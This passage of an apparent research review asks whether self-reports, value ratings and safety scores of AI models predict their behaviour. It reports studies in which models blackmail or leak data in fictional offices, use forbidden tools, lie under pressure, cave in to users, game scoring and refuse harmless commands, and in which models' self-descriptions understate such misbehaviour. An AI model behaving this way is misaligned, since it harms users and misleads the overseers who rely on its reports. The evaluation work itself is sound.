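The best evidence for a trait-like score comes from Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*. They gave models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI system must decide whether to report another for falsifying the results of medical trials that seem to be helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled each action with the values it served, from a list of 16. A value's rating rose when the model picked an action that served it over one that served other values, much as a chess player's rating rises after a win.

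These ratings come from models' choices, which can contradict their stated values. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values matter more, both ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but privacy ranked first in both models' choices in the dilemmas. Across all 16 values, the rankings from stated values and from choices were weakly negatively correlated for both models.

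Chiu and colleagues first show that the values predict risky behaviour within the dilemmas. Actions that served truthfulness, for example, were 78% less likely than other actions to involve seeking power. But the values and the risks are two descriptions of the same choices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied both, so this does not test prediction as the bank would understand it.

They also compared the ratings with scores on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and biological weapons, where a higher score means a safer model. Across 28 models, the rank correlation was 0.51 for privacy, 0.43 for truthfulness and 0.40 for respect. It was negative for care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) and sustainability (−0.55). These are six of 16 correlations, with no correction for the number tested. They are also not independent, because a model that chooses one value more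 often must choose others less often. Even so, they are much stronger than most of the correlations for questionnaires, and HarmBench tests a different kind of behaviour from the choices behind the ratings.

Chiu and colleagues did not control for developer, size or refusal rate, but they published each model's ratings and scores, so we can add developer as a control ourselves. The table covers 25 of the 28 models.

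| Developer | Models | Average HarmBench score | Average privacy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 93.3 | 1,147 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 84.3 | 1,124 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 70.3 | 1,142 |
| Google | 5 | 69.3 | 1,067 |
| Meta | 4 | 58.9 | 1,069 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 49.7 | 1,052 |
| Mistral | 3 | 47.5 | 1,091 |

The privacy rating alone explains 28% of the variance in HarmBench scores among these models, while developer labels alone explain 82%. Random groups of the same sizes would explain about 25%. Adding the privacy rating to the developer labels increases the variance explained by less than 0.01 percentage points. Adding truthfulness, respect or care instead increases it by less than one percentage point.

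Privacy ratings appear to predict behaviour mostly because they differ between developers. Differences between developers account for 62% of the variance in the ratings. Among models from the same developer, the pattern disappears. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest privacy rating of all 25 models but the lowest HarmBench score of the three Claude models.

The partial correlation is almost exactly zero, but with so few models per developer, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45, so there may still be a moderate link within developers. Even a correlation of 0.45 would mean that the privacy rating explains less than four additional percentage points of the variance in HarmBench scores, because only 18% is left to explain once the developer is known. A buyer who already knows who made a model would therefore learn little about its HarmBench score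 from its privacy rating.

Developers don't always differ this much in the values their models choose. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), another test of value choices, two models from the same developer gave the same answer 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for models from different developers. So the developer label may explain less of the prediction for other values or dilemmas.

Size is a less likely explanation for Chiu and colleagues' result, because larger and smaller models of the same family mostly ranked the values alike. Refusal rate is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it. The safe response to a HarmBench request is usually a refusal, so a model's refusal rate on other harmful requests would probably predict its HarmBench score very well. Its refusal rate on harmless requests might not, because studies disagree widely about whether models that refuse harmless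 requests are also safer.

### Do safety scores predict anything beyond knowledge?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar test on safety scores, which serve the same purpose as personality readings for a company choosing a model. They tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Their baseline was a knowledge score, the average of a model's scores on MMLU and GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. They then checked whether a safety score was still related to other behaviour after removing what the knowledge score predicted.

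One of the safety scores couldn't reliably beat a constant answer. R-Judge shows a model records of agents at work and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

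In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records as safe but scored only 0.702. A caution score could have the same flaw if a model that declines everything scored highly on it.

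The knowledge score was the better predictor of ordinary usefulness, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. After controlling for it, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between task success and any of the three safety scores they could test on enough models. The strongest partial correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

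One safety score did predict something that knowledge could not. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its safety score had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering forbidden requests. Allowing for models that share a developer, the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. The two tests also measure nearly the same thing, since both test whether a model complies with harmful requests. AgentHarm's partial correlation was only 0.13 when the criterion was whether a model blackmails someone or leaks information in a fictional office. This resembles the Army's results, where temperament scores predicted best when they described something close to the behaviour being predicted.

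Wang and colleagues did not control for developer, model size, refusal rate or answer length. In a larger group of models, they found that developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in the models' ranks on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks, after adjusting for knowledge. The correlation of 0.72 might therefore shrink considerably if they entered developer into the regression first.

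Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among the first seven models with results on both tests, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed to complete more of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 for those seven models, but +0.02 for 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

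## Does a reading describe this model or AI systems in general?

Suppose the bank's model writes that it would hesitate longer before deleting customer records than before deleting an old draft, and tests show that it does. The description is accurate, but nearly every other model would behave the same way, so the bank has learned only about AI models in general. This can happen when a reading has to predict how a single model's behaviour changes from one situation to another, but not when researchers rank models against one another, because a pattern that all models share can't explain why one scores higher than another.

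### Knowing the group and knowing the individual

Psychologists met this problem when they studied how well people judge each other. In a typical experiment, a judge guesses how another person answered a questionnaire, and the researchers score how closely the guesses match the real answers. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed algebraically that this score mixes four kinds of knowledge. The last column of the table lists the equivalent of each for AI models that give in when a user objects.

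| Component | What the judge knows about people | The equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high answers are on average | How often models cave in overall |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers overall | Which models cave in more |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers from people in general | Which subjects models in general cave in on |
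| Differential accuracy | Which people answer a particular question unusually high | Which models cave in unusually often on a particular subject |

Cronbach points out that a judge can know the norms of a group very well and still be unable to tell its members apart. Psychologists now also call the first skill normative accuracy and the second distinctive accuracy. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that most people resemble the average person, so someone who describes the average will seem to understand a stranger quite well.

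Cronbach also worked out how far a judge should distinguish between individuals. The squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth. Suppose IQs in a school have a standard deviation of 16, and a teacher's estimates correlate with them at 0.40 (an invented figure). If the estimates are spread as widely as the real scores, the average squared error is 307. Giving every pupil the average IQ would reduce it to 256. Shrinking the estimates to a standard deviation of 6.4 would reduce it to 215, the lowest the teacher can achieve.

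The bank could make the teacher's mistake by taking large differences between caution scores at face value. Its forecasts may then be worse than if it had treated all models alike, even though the score is related to behaviour. Cronbach cites evidence from the psychologist Gage that people make this mistake too. Judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

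### Measuring how much there is to know

Blandfort and Pawar designed their study around this distinction. They ran nine evaluations on 12 model entries from six developers. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without reasoning. They compared 15 ways of predicting how a model's behaviour varies across the situations in each evaluation.

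To guard against fooling themselves, they split the situations in eight of the nine evaluations into two sets. They used one set to choose each method's wording and settings, wrote down 13 outcomes they expected, and only then scored the other set, once. Nine of the 13 predictions held, one held partly, and three failed. They used the ninth evaluation, on blackmail and similar behaviour, only for testing.

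Even a perfect forecast wouldn't correlate perfectly with measured behaviour, because the measurements contain noise. If a model truly caves in on 20% of law questions and the researchers ask 20 of them, the measured rate will typically be off by about nine percentage points. The noise ceiling is the correlation a perfect forecast would reach with these noisy measurements. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements from each model's measured rates and calculated how well the repeats agreed. This agreement is called the reliability, and the ceiling is its square root, so a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.90.

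They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, since a low correlation there could just be noise. Of the 108 combinations, they dropped six for this reason and nine because the model never showed the behaviour, leaving 93.

The ceiling also lets us estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own. If r is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the ceiling, the model-specific share is

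1 − (r / c)².

With a correlation of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90, the model-specific share is 56%. In the study it ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for breaking an airline's policy. If a self-description fails to predict exam accuracy better than the cross-model mean, that failure tells us little, because there was hardly anything specific to the model to describe. The share is an upper limit on what a self-description could add to the cross-model mean, and it would change if the comparison used different models.

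### Asking about "you" and asking about AI agents

In the simplest method, a researcher describes a situation and asks the model in how many of 100 such cases it would act in a certain way. In a version that gives the model more information, the researcher shows it the exact test items and asks it to predict its own result on each. For both versions, Blandfort and Pawar also asked a control question about capable AI agents in general. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured rates on the test data.

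| Behaviour | Itself, from a description | Itself, from the exact items | AI agents in general, from the exact items | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Caving in when the user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
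| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour. Seeing the exact items improved the models' predictions a good deal, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The scores were 0.24 for questions about themselves and 0.28 for questions about agents in general, a difference within the noise (the 95% interval for self minus general runs from −0.10 to 0.03). The models were therefore not using knowledge that only they had.

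When Blandfort and Pawar averaged what the other models had predicted about themselves, the average did even better, correlating at 0.35 with the target model's behaviour. Averaging gives this method an advantage because the errors of individual models partly cancel out. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

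In a smaller experiment on the development data, six models predicted one another's strong and weak exam subjects by name. Llama 3.3's forecast of its own accuracy had a correlation of only 0.07 with its actual accuracy, while the other five models' forecasts for Llama had correlations of 0.29 to 0.50.

A model's past record helps predict its behaviour, even when a different model makes the prediction. Given its own measured rates in other situations, a model scored 0.19 when predicting its rates in the remaining ones. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, scored 0.28. Self-reports from more capable models weren't clearly better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

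Training can teach a model to predict itself, but only narrowly. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 to predict features of its next response, such as the second word, and its accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The score for its self-reports about how it behaves across situations hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

### What is left after the cross-model mean

The cross-model mean reached 0.53 without using any answers from the target model. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate behaviour that models share from behaviour specific to one model, and they caution that it is "not a baseline that self-prediction methods must beat". It also requires earlier measurements of other models in the same situations, which a questionnaire doesn't. If the bank has an unusual task that nobody has tested, it has no cross-model mean, and the easiest baseline to compare with a self-report is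 the answer to the same question about AI agents in general.

Where the mean exists, we can test whether a self-description predicts anything beyond it. After controlling for the mean, the partial correlation was 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) for the plain self-report and 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) for predictions from the exact items. The latter was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. This gain is real but small, accounting for less than 2% of the variance the mean leaves unexplained, and most of it came from the evaluations of demographic bias and caving in. It may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that reads the items carefully might notice something about AI models in general that wasn't apparent from this group's results.

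Blandfort and Pawar also tried combining the two forecasts on the development data. A combination with fitted weights reached 0.56, about the same as the cross-model mean alone on the same seven evaluations. Equal weights gave 0.51, so here too, giving a weak predictor too much weight made the forecast worse.

The cross-model mean failed on the airline policy evaluation. The model plays a customer-service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The booking system allows the forbidden change, so only the model's refusal prevents it. Models differed so much in which requests they gave in to that the mean correlated at −0.09 with the target's behaviour. A good personality reading would be most valuable here, but the model's own prediction from the items reached only 0.11. Both numbers are weak evidence because each model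 has only seven test situations, and with seven points a single correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

Observing a model can also give better predictions than asking it about itself or averaging other models' behaviour. In one method, GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from the description of each situation, and the researchers recorded what the target model did in them. This was the most expensive method and averaged only 0.14, but on blackmail and similar behaviour it reached 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the cross-model mean. Its score on those behaviours was lower (0.27) when GPT-5.5 had seen the real test items. GPT-5.5 then copied their format, an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

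### The same denial from every model

Naming the model in the question changed the answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The predictions about AI agents in general were slightly less accurate, missing the measured rates by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for self-reports. They overestimated the rate of picking a wrong answer for extra points by 31 percentage points, while self-reports were nearly right.

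In the forbidden-tool evaluation, a buyer could not have distinguished the models by their answers alone, because every model said it would never use the tool. That was true of GPT-5.5, which did not use it in any of the ten test situations. Among the models that Blandfort and Pawar could score, the same answer understated the actual rate of use by 42 points on average.

The researchers excluded GPT-5.5 from that evaluation because it never misbehaved, so its correct denial doesn't count in its favour in the results. The study therefore can't show whether another reading would have identified GPT-5.5 as the safer model to buy.

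### When the earlier answer is still in the conversation

Perhaps the questions were too broad. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, whereas the intention to perform that behaviour correlates with performing it at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared a Big Five questionnaire with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, with questions about one action in one setting, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game.

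Eleven models answered both the Big Five questionnaire and the specific questions, and did four tasks. Answers were correlated with behaviour across each model's runs. For the Big Five, three of 88 correlations were significant, no more than the four or so expected by chance. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better as long as the task followed in the same conversation. Their average correlation was then 0.40, excluding the implicit bias task, which is similar to that found in people.

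| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the model can still see its earlier answers, which may be enough to explain the success there. The questionnaires also came in opposing versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and either may have worked like an instruction.

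For sycophancy, the evidence supports this explanation. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), so their self-descriptions hadn't simply drifted. But their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed from the conversation, which means the questionnaire was influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A model's sycophancy in a run without the questionnaire had no relation to its sycophancy in the matching run with it. For the largest Qwen model, the correlation was −0.96, meaning that the runs with the most sycophancy in one set-up had the least in the other.

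Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall when tested in separate conversations instead of a single one. Claude's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The large Qwen model's fell from 0.72 to −0.14, though its single-conversation result would have made it seem one of the most self-aware models in the study.

The link for implicit bias survived, but a model gave more stereotyped answers, not fewer, in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A bank could use such a score only if it knew in advance to reverse it.

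The best evidence that a reading carries over to a new conversation is for honesty, but the two conversations shared a temperature, a random seed and a standing instruction. If one instruction makes a model both describe itself as careful with its confidence and act that way, the bank could make the same prediction from the instruction, which it wrote itself. A nested test would enter those settings as predictors first, then check whether the reading improves the prediction. These correlations also don't show whether another model's answers would have predicted the behaviour equally well. Most of the self-reports in Blandfort and Pawar's study failed that control.

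When the models played 30 different personas, their self-descriptions became more stable from one conversation to the next, but no model gained a link it had lacked before, and the link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Stated preferences have predicted behaviour better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72, and asked which of the two had the more positive impact on the world. They measured behaviour in separate queries, so the earlier answers couldn't influence it. In one task, a user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice correlated with the ranking from their earlier choices at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients,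 the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These are by far the highest correlations between a model's statements and its behaviour in any of the studies discussed here, but the two questions are nearly the same. A model that has named the recipient that does the most good will naturally recommend it to a donor. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similar success with seven models. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices between outcomes predicted 94% of the rest, but those were also choices of the same kind.

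Refusals are a better test, because declining to answer is a different act from choosing. The models often refused to give donation advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who asks about a recipient the model ranks low might get less help without knowing why.

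The link mostly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and told them that a correct answer would win a prize, which the user would donate to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favoured the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Even the strongest effect was tiny, with accuracy rising from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks with software tools, preferences made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to find a modest one.

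Two models from the same provider also showed opposite patterns of refusal on the reading questions. One refused more often when the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low (correlation 0.69), while the other refused more often for recipients it ranked high (−0.54). Knowing a model's provider or its preferences would not have let a buyer predict which pattern it would show.

It is unclear whether the donation results describe individual models. Most models may rank the recipients in a similar order. If so, one model's ranking would predict another model's advice almost as well as that other model's own ranking does. Slama and colleagues could check this without querying the models again, because they already have five rankings and five sets of advice for the same 72 recipients.

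## Is it fair to control for the developer?

Even a reading that describes one particular model can look worthless in a regression that already includes the developer. Suppose a developer trains its models to be careful, and this carefulness makes them ask before deleting customer records. The developer's name then predicts the behaviour only because of the trait. The nested test enters the name first and attributes to it all the predictive power it shares with the caution score, so the score may add almost nothing. Anyone who believes in the trait could object that the test removes the effect it was meant to detect.

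The objection is partly right. How much it matters depends on what causes what, and on whether the bank wants to predict a model's behaviour or explain it.

### Three ways to connect developer, trait and behaviour

Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, recommends drawing assumptions of this kind as arrows that run from causes to effects. In one possible drawing, the developer causes two separate things:

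careful tone ← developer → asks before deleting

One team at a company might train the company's models to write carefully while another trains them never to delete files without approval. Tone and behaviour would then correlate across developers, even though changing a model's tone wouldn't change what it deletes. In that case the developer is a confounder, a common cause of both, and controlling for it removes a misleading correlation.

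The objection has a different drawing in mind:

developer's training → caution → asks before deleting

Here, controlling for the developer doesn't bias the estimate of caution's effect. Among models from the same developer, the more cautious ones should still ask more often. But if each developer's models are about equally cautious, little variation remains within developers, and noise makes up more of it. In Chiu and colleagues' study of value choices, differences between developers accounted for 62% of the variance in privacy ratings. If noise made up 20% of the total variance in such a score, it would make up more than half of the 38% left within developers. The score's reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.47, and a real trait could easily go undetected.

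Refusals and answer length raise a different problem, because caution may cause them:

caution → refusals and warnings

Rohrer's rule of thumb is to avoid controlling for anything that the supposed cause influences. If cautious models refuse more requests, holding the refusal rate constant removes some of the variation in caution. Controlling for the refusal rate can also create a false pattern, because some products run a separate filter that blocks requests before the model sees them. Caution and the filter both raise the refusal rate, so among products with the same refusal rate, the more cautious models tend to have weaker filters. If the filters also stop risky deletions, caution will seem to prevent fewer deletions than it really does, and may even seem to cause them.

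Whether to control for answer length depends on why longer answers get higher caution scores. A cautious model may write longer answers because it adds warnings, in which case controlling for length is a mistake. But a judge may also mistake length for caution, in which case the control is necessary. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that a badly chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than no control.

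It is fair to control for the developer when estimating caution's effect on behaviour, provided the sample has enough variation among models from the same developer. Refusals and length are more doubtful controls for this purpose.

### A real trait can add very little

In the bank's first example, easily obtained facts explained 40% of the variance in declined tasks, a caution score explained 30%, and the two together explained 42%. If the developer is the only such fact, and we treat it as a single number for simplicity, these figures could come from a chain in which the developer correlates at 0.90 with a model's true caution, and true caution correlates at 0.70 with the share of risky tasks the model declines. The caution score, a noisy measure, correlates at 0.78 with true caution.

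If the developer, the caution score and declined tasks are related only through true caution, we can multiply the correlations. The developer correlates with declined tasks at 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and so explains 40% of the variance. The caution score correlates with them at 0.78 × 0.70 = 0.55 and so explains 30%. Together, the developer and the score explain 42%. True caution explains 49% in this example and is the only reason the developer predicts declined tasks. Yet the score adds only two percentage points to what the developer already explains.

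The bank's measurements would all be the same if, in place of true caution, a training recipe with the same three correlations made models sound careful and, separately, made them decline risky tasks. No regression on these data could show whether caution causes the behaviour or the recipe causes both the behaviour and the careful tone.

The bank doesn't need to know which is true if it is choosing among models from developers it already has data on. It knows who made each model, so the score adds two points either way. A small ΔR² is evidence about whether a reading of a trait is useful, not about whether the trait exists.

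Researchers could test the first by training one copy of a model to be more cautious, leaving another copy alone, and comparing how often each deletes files without asking. In the closest result so far, from *The Personality Illusion*, telling models to be agreeable changed their self-descriptions far more than their sycophancy. That is evidence against a simple causal link from the self-described trait to the behaviour, though an instruction is a much weaker intervention than training.

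The opposite mistake is to treat a gain in prediction as proof of a separate trait. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather raises both, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still significant. Ice cream sales still predict deaths because they carry information about the temperature that the ratings missed.

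A caution score could improve on a noisy refusal rate in the same way, just because it is a second measure of how readily a model refuses. Hunsley and Meyer point out that this gain is welcome if the goal is only to predict, but irrelevant if the researcher wants to show that the new test measures something different. With more data, the researcher is more likely to conclude falsely that it does. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30 cases and a reliability of 0.40, a predictor with no effect of its own passes the significance test 12% of the time. In another, with 30,000 cases, it passes 76% of the time, even though the underlying correlations are much weaker.

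### Can the credit be shared?

In the bank's example, the developer and the caution score share 28 of the 42 points. Whichever enters the regression first gets all 28.

| Order of entry | Credit to developer | Credit to caution score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first | 40 | 2 |
| Caution score first | 12 | 30 |
| Average of the two orders | 26 | 16 |

LeBreton, Hargis and colleagues (2007), in *A multidimensional approach for evaluating variables in organizational research and practice*, object that the usual test gives new variables no credit for predictive power they share with existing ones. They also argue that it doesn't show how important each variable is in the regression. They propose reporting general dominance weights and relative weights alongside it.

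The last row of the table gives the general dominance weights. With three predictors there would be six orders to average, and with four, 24. *Tools to Support Relative Importance Analysis* notes that these averages are the same as Shapley values, which Mertens and colleagues used to divide up the variance in exam scores. *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis*, a guide on CRAN, the main software archive for the statistical language R, explains that full dominance analysis adds two stricter comparisons. The strictest is whether one predictor adds more than another to every possible combination of the rest. Relative weights are a shortcut for dividing the credit. The method replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins, works out how much each stand-in explains, and assigns that credit back to the original predictors.

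A seller of personality profiles would prefer to quote 16 points instead of 2, but half of that average comes from an order in which the bank learns the caution score before it learns who made the model, which hardly ever happens. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, rejects measures that depend on the order of entry, except in the rare cases when predictors have a natural order. A purchase is one of those cases, because the buyer knows the developer's name before anyone runs a test.

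A predictor can also get a sizeable Shapley share while adding nothing to the other predictors. Chiu and colleagues' privacy rating explained 28% of the variance in HarmBench scores by itself but none beyond what the developer labels explained, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, 14 points. According to Grömping, PMVD is the only known way of dividing the variance that never gives a negative share and always gives zero to a predictor whose weight in the full regression is zero.

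These shares also don't settle whether the trait is real, because they come from the same correlations that fitted both of the bank's causal explanations. Grömping finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures and recommends them only for a rough assessment where good theory is lacking. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) says the measures were designed to explain a finished regression. Some earlier studies warned against using them to choose predictors, but more recent work has begun to question that warning.

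The natural order is less clear for the refusal rate. If the bank has measured neither refusals nor caution, it should compare how much each would add to the developer's name and how much each would cost to measure. Hunsley and Meyer accept that what counts as easily collected information varies by setting. They also suggest entering fixed characteristics that may influence personality, such as a person's sex, before personality scores. The developer is such a characteristic, because a model's caution can't change who trained it.

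Incremental validity depends on which variables enter the analysis first. Hunsley and Meyer call it "doubly conditional" because it varies with the baseline as well as with the sample and the outcome. They recommend publishing the correlations among all the variables so that other researchers can try a different order.

### When the developer's name is little help

A new developer has no record, so its name doesn't help predict how its models will behave. A personality reading could be much more useful here than it is for models from familiar companies. Chiu and colleagues' privacy ratings added nothing to the developer labels, but when the ratings and HarmBench scores are averaged within each of the seven developers, the averages correlate at about 0.75. Someone considering an eighth developer might therefore learn something from its models' privacy ratings. With only seven points, though,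 the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.96. The estimate may also be inflated, because privacy had one of the stronger correlations among the 16 values tested.

The causal question matters for prediction in this case. If caution prevents careless deletions, a cautious model from a new developer should also ask before deleting. But if established developers just happen to train both a careful tone and a habit of asking, a new developer could copy the tone without the habit. A caution score based on tone would then fail for models from new developers, about which the bank had no other information.

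For a fine-tuned model, the original developer's name identifies only the starting point. Half of the medical models in Nakao and Takemoto's robot study were safer than their originals and half were not, so the direction of change is hard to guess. A reading might detect the change, but only if researchers take it from the adapted model. They would also have to compare it with a fresh refusal count, which is easy to collect.

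Two versions from one family have the same developer, so the developer's name can't be used to tell them apart. Rohrer describes how psychologists use identical twins for comparisons like this. In one study, more religious people were less likely to be delinquent, but within pairs of identical twins, the more religious twin was no less delinquent. This suggests that genes or family background, rather than religion, explained the original correlation. Researchers could check, over many pairs of versions, whether the one with the higher caution score also turns down risky tasks more often. If it does, the developer can't be the explanation. The versions are less alike than identical twins, since they usually differ in size or release date. The bank could therefore choose the larger or newer version without using the score, and the score would have to improve on that choice.

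Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, can alter the model's behaviour even when its developer, family and size stay the same. MedGemma, for example, refused nearly every harmless command after a single reminder to behave responsibly. Any personality reading or refusal rate measured under the old prompt is then out of date. Repeating a questionnaire may not help, because instructions can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. The bank would probably learn more from a short trial of the new prompt on realistic tasks.

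### How much improvement is worth paying for?

Hunsley and Meyer base their benchmark for a third predictor, a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20, on typical results in psychology. If two unrelated predictors each correlate at 0.30 with an outcome, their combined correlation is 0.42, and a third that meets the benchmark raises this to between 0.45 and 0.47. The benchmark does not include cost, and psychologists seldom have a baseline as strong as the developer labels in Chiu and colleagues' data. Those labels left only 18% of the variance unexplained, so a semipartial correlation of 0.20 would account for more than a fifth of the remaining variance.

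The bank can estimate the value of a gain more directly. Suppose it has ten models to choose from, and the shares of risky tasks they decline have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The best of ten typically lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If the bank picks the model with the highest forecast, it can expect that model to exceed the average by

1.54 × 15 × R,

where R is the correlation between forecasts and behaviour. With the developer alone, R is 0.63 and the expected advantage is 14.6 points. Adding the caution score raises R to 0.65 and the advantage to 15.0 points. The chosen model would decline roughly 40 more tasks out of every 10,000 risky ones. If each of those tasks would have cost the bank $100, the score is worth about $4,000 per 10,000 tasks.

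The same score could be more useful for choosing between two versions from one family, because the developer's name can't distinguish them. Suppose the share of tasks declined has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within the family and correlates with the score at 0.40. The higher of two values typically lies 0.564 standard deviations above average, so choosing by the score gains 0.564 × 10 × 0.40, or about 2.3 points. This is roughly 230 tasks in 10,000, nearly six times as many as before. But the 0.40 is invented, and privacy ratings had almost no correlation with safety among models from the same developer.

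Any reading is less useful when the behaviour is rare, as with the honesty test. A reading may still be worthwhile if a single failure would be disastrous, but the bank would have to include that harm in its calculation instead of relying on ΔR².

A paid profile should also have to predict behaviour better than a free one. Hunsley and Meyer describe a challenge by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who compared commercial personality questionnaires with free versions of the same scales. In his first results, the commercial tests had no clear advantage in prediction, though they came with extras such as comparison data and scoring tools. A bank that is offered a commercial profile of AI models could compare it with a published questionnaire in the same way.

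### Gains that come too easily

A large gain can mean that the predictor and the criterion partly measure the same thing. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, an intelligence test seems to predict teachers' ratings of their pupils' intelligence, but the teachers had already seen the results. They call this criterion contamination. The bank would have the same problem if the person grading the model's office work knew its caution score.

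The overlap can also come from a shared source. If parents fill in a questionnaire about their child and a psychologist then bases the diagnosis on an interview with the same parents, the questionnaire will predict the diagnosis too well. Similarly, if the same AI judge rated a model's caution and later graded the model's behaviour, the judge's biases would affect both scores. Reliability checks won't reveal this, because a consistent bias makes a measure look more reliable.

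Overlap with the criterion can also favour the baseline. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, the parents' advantage makes it harder for teachers' ratings to add anything. If the criterion is the share of tasks a model declines, a refusal rate has a similar advantage, and a caution score may look useless beside it. The bank could avoid much of this problem by counting something that neither measure includes, such as the number of folders a model deletes without approval.

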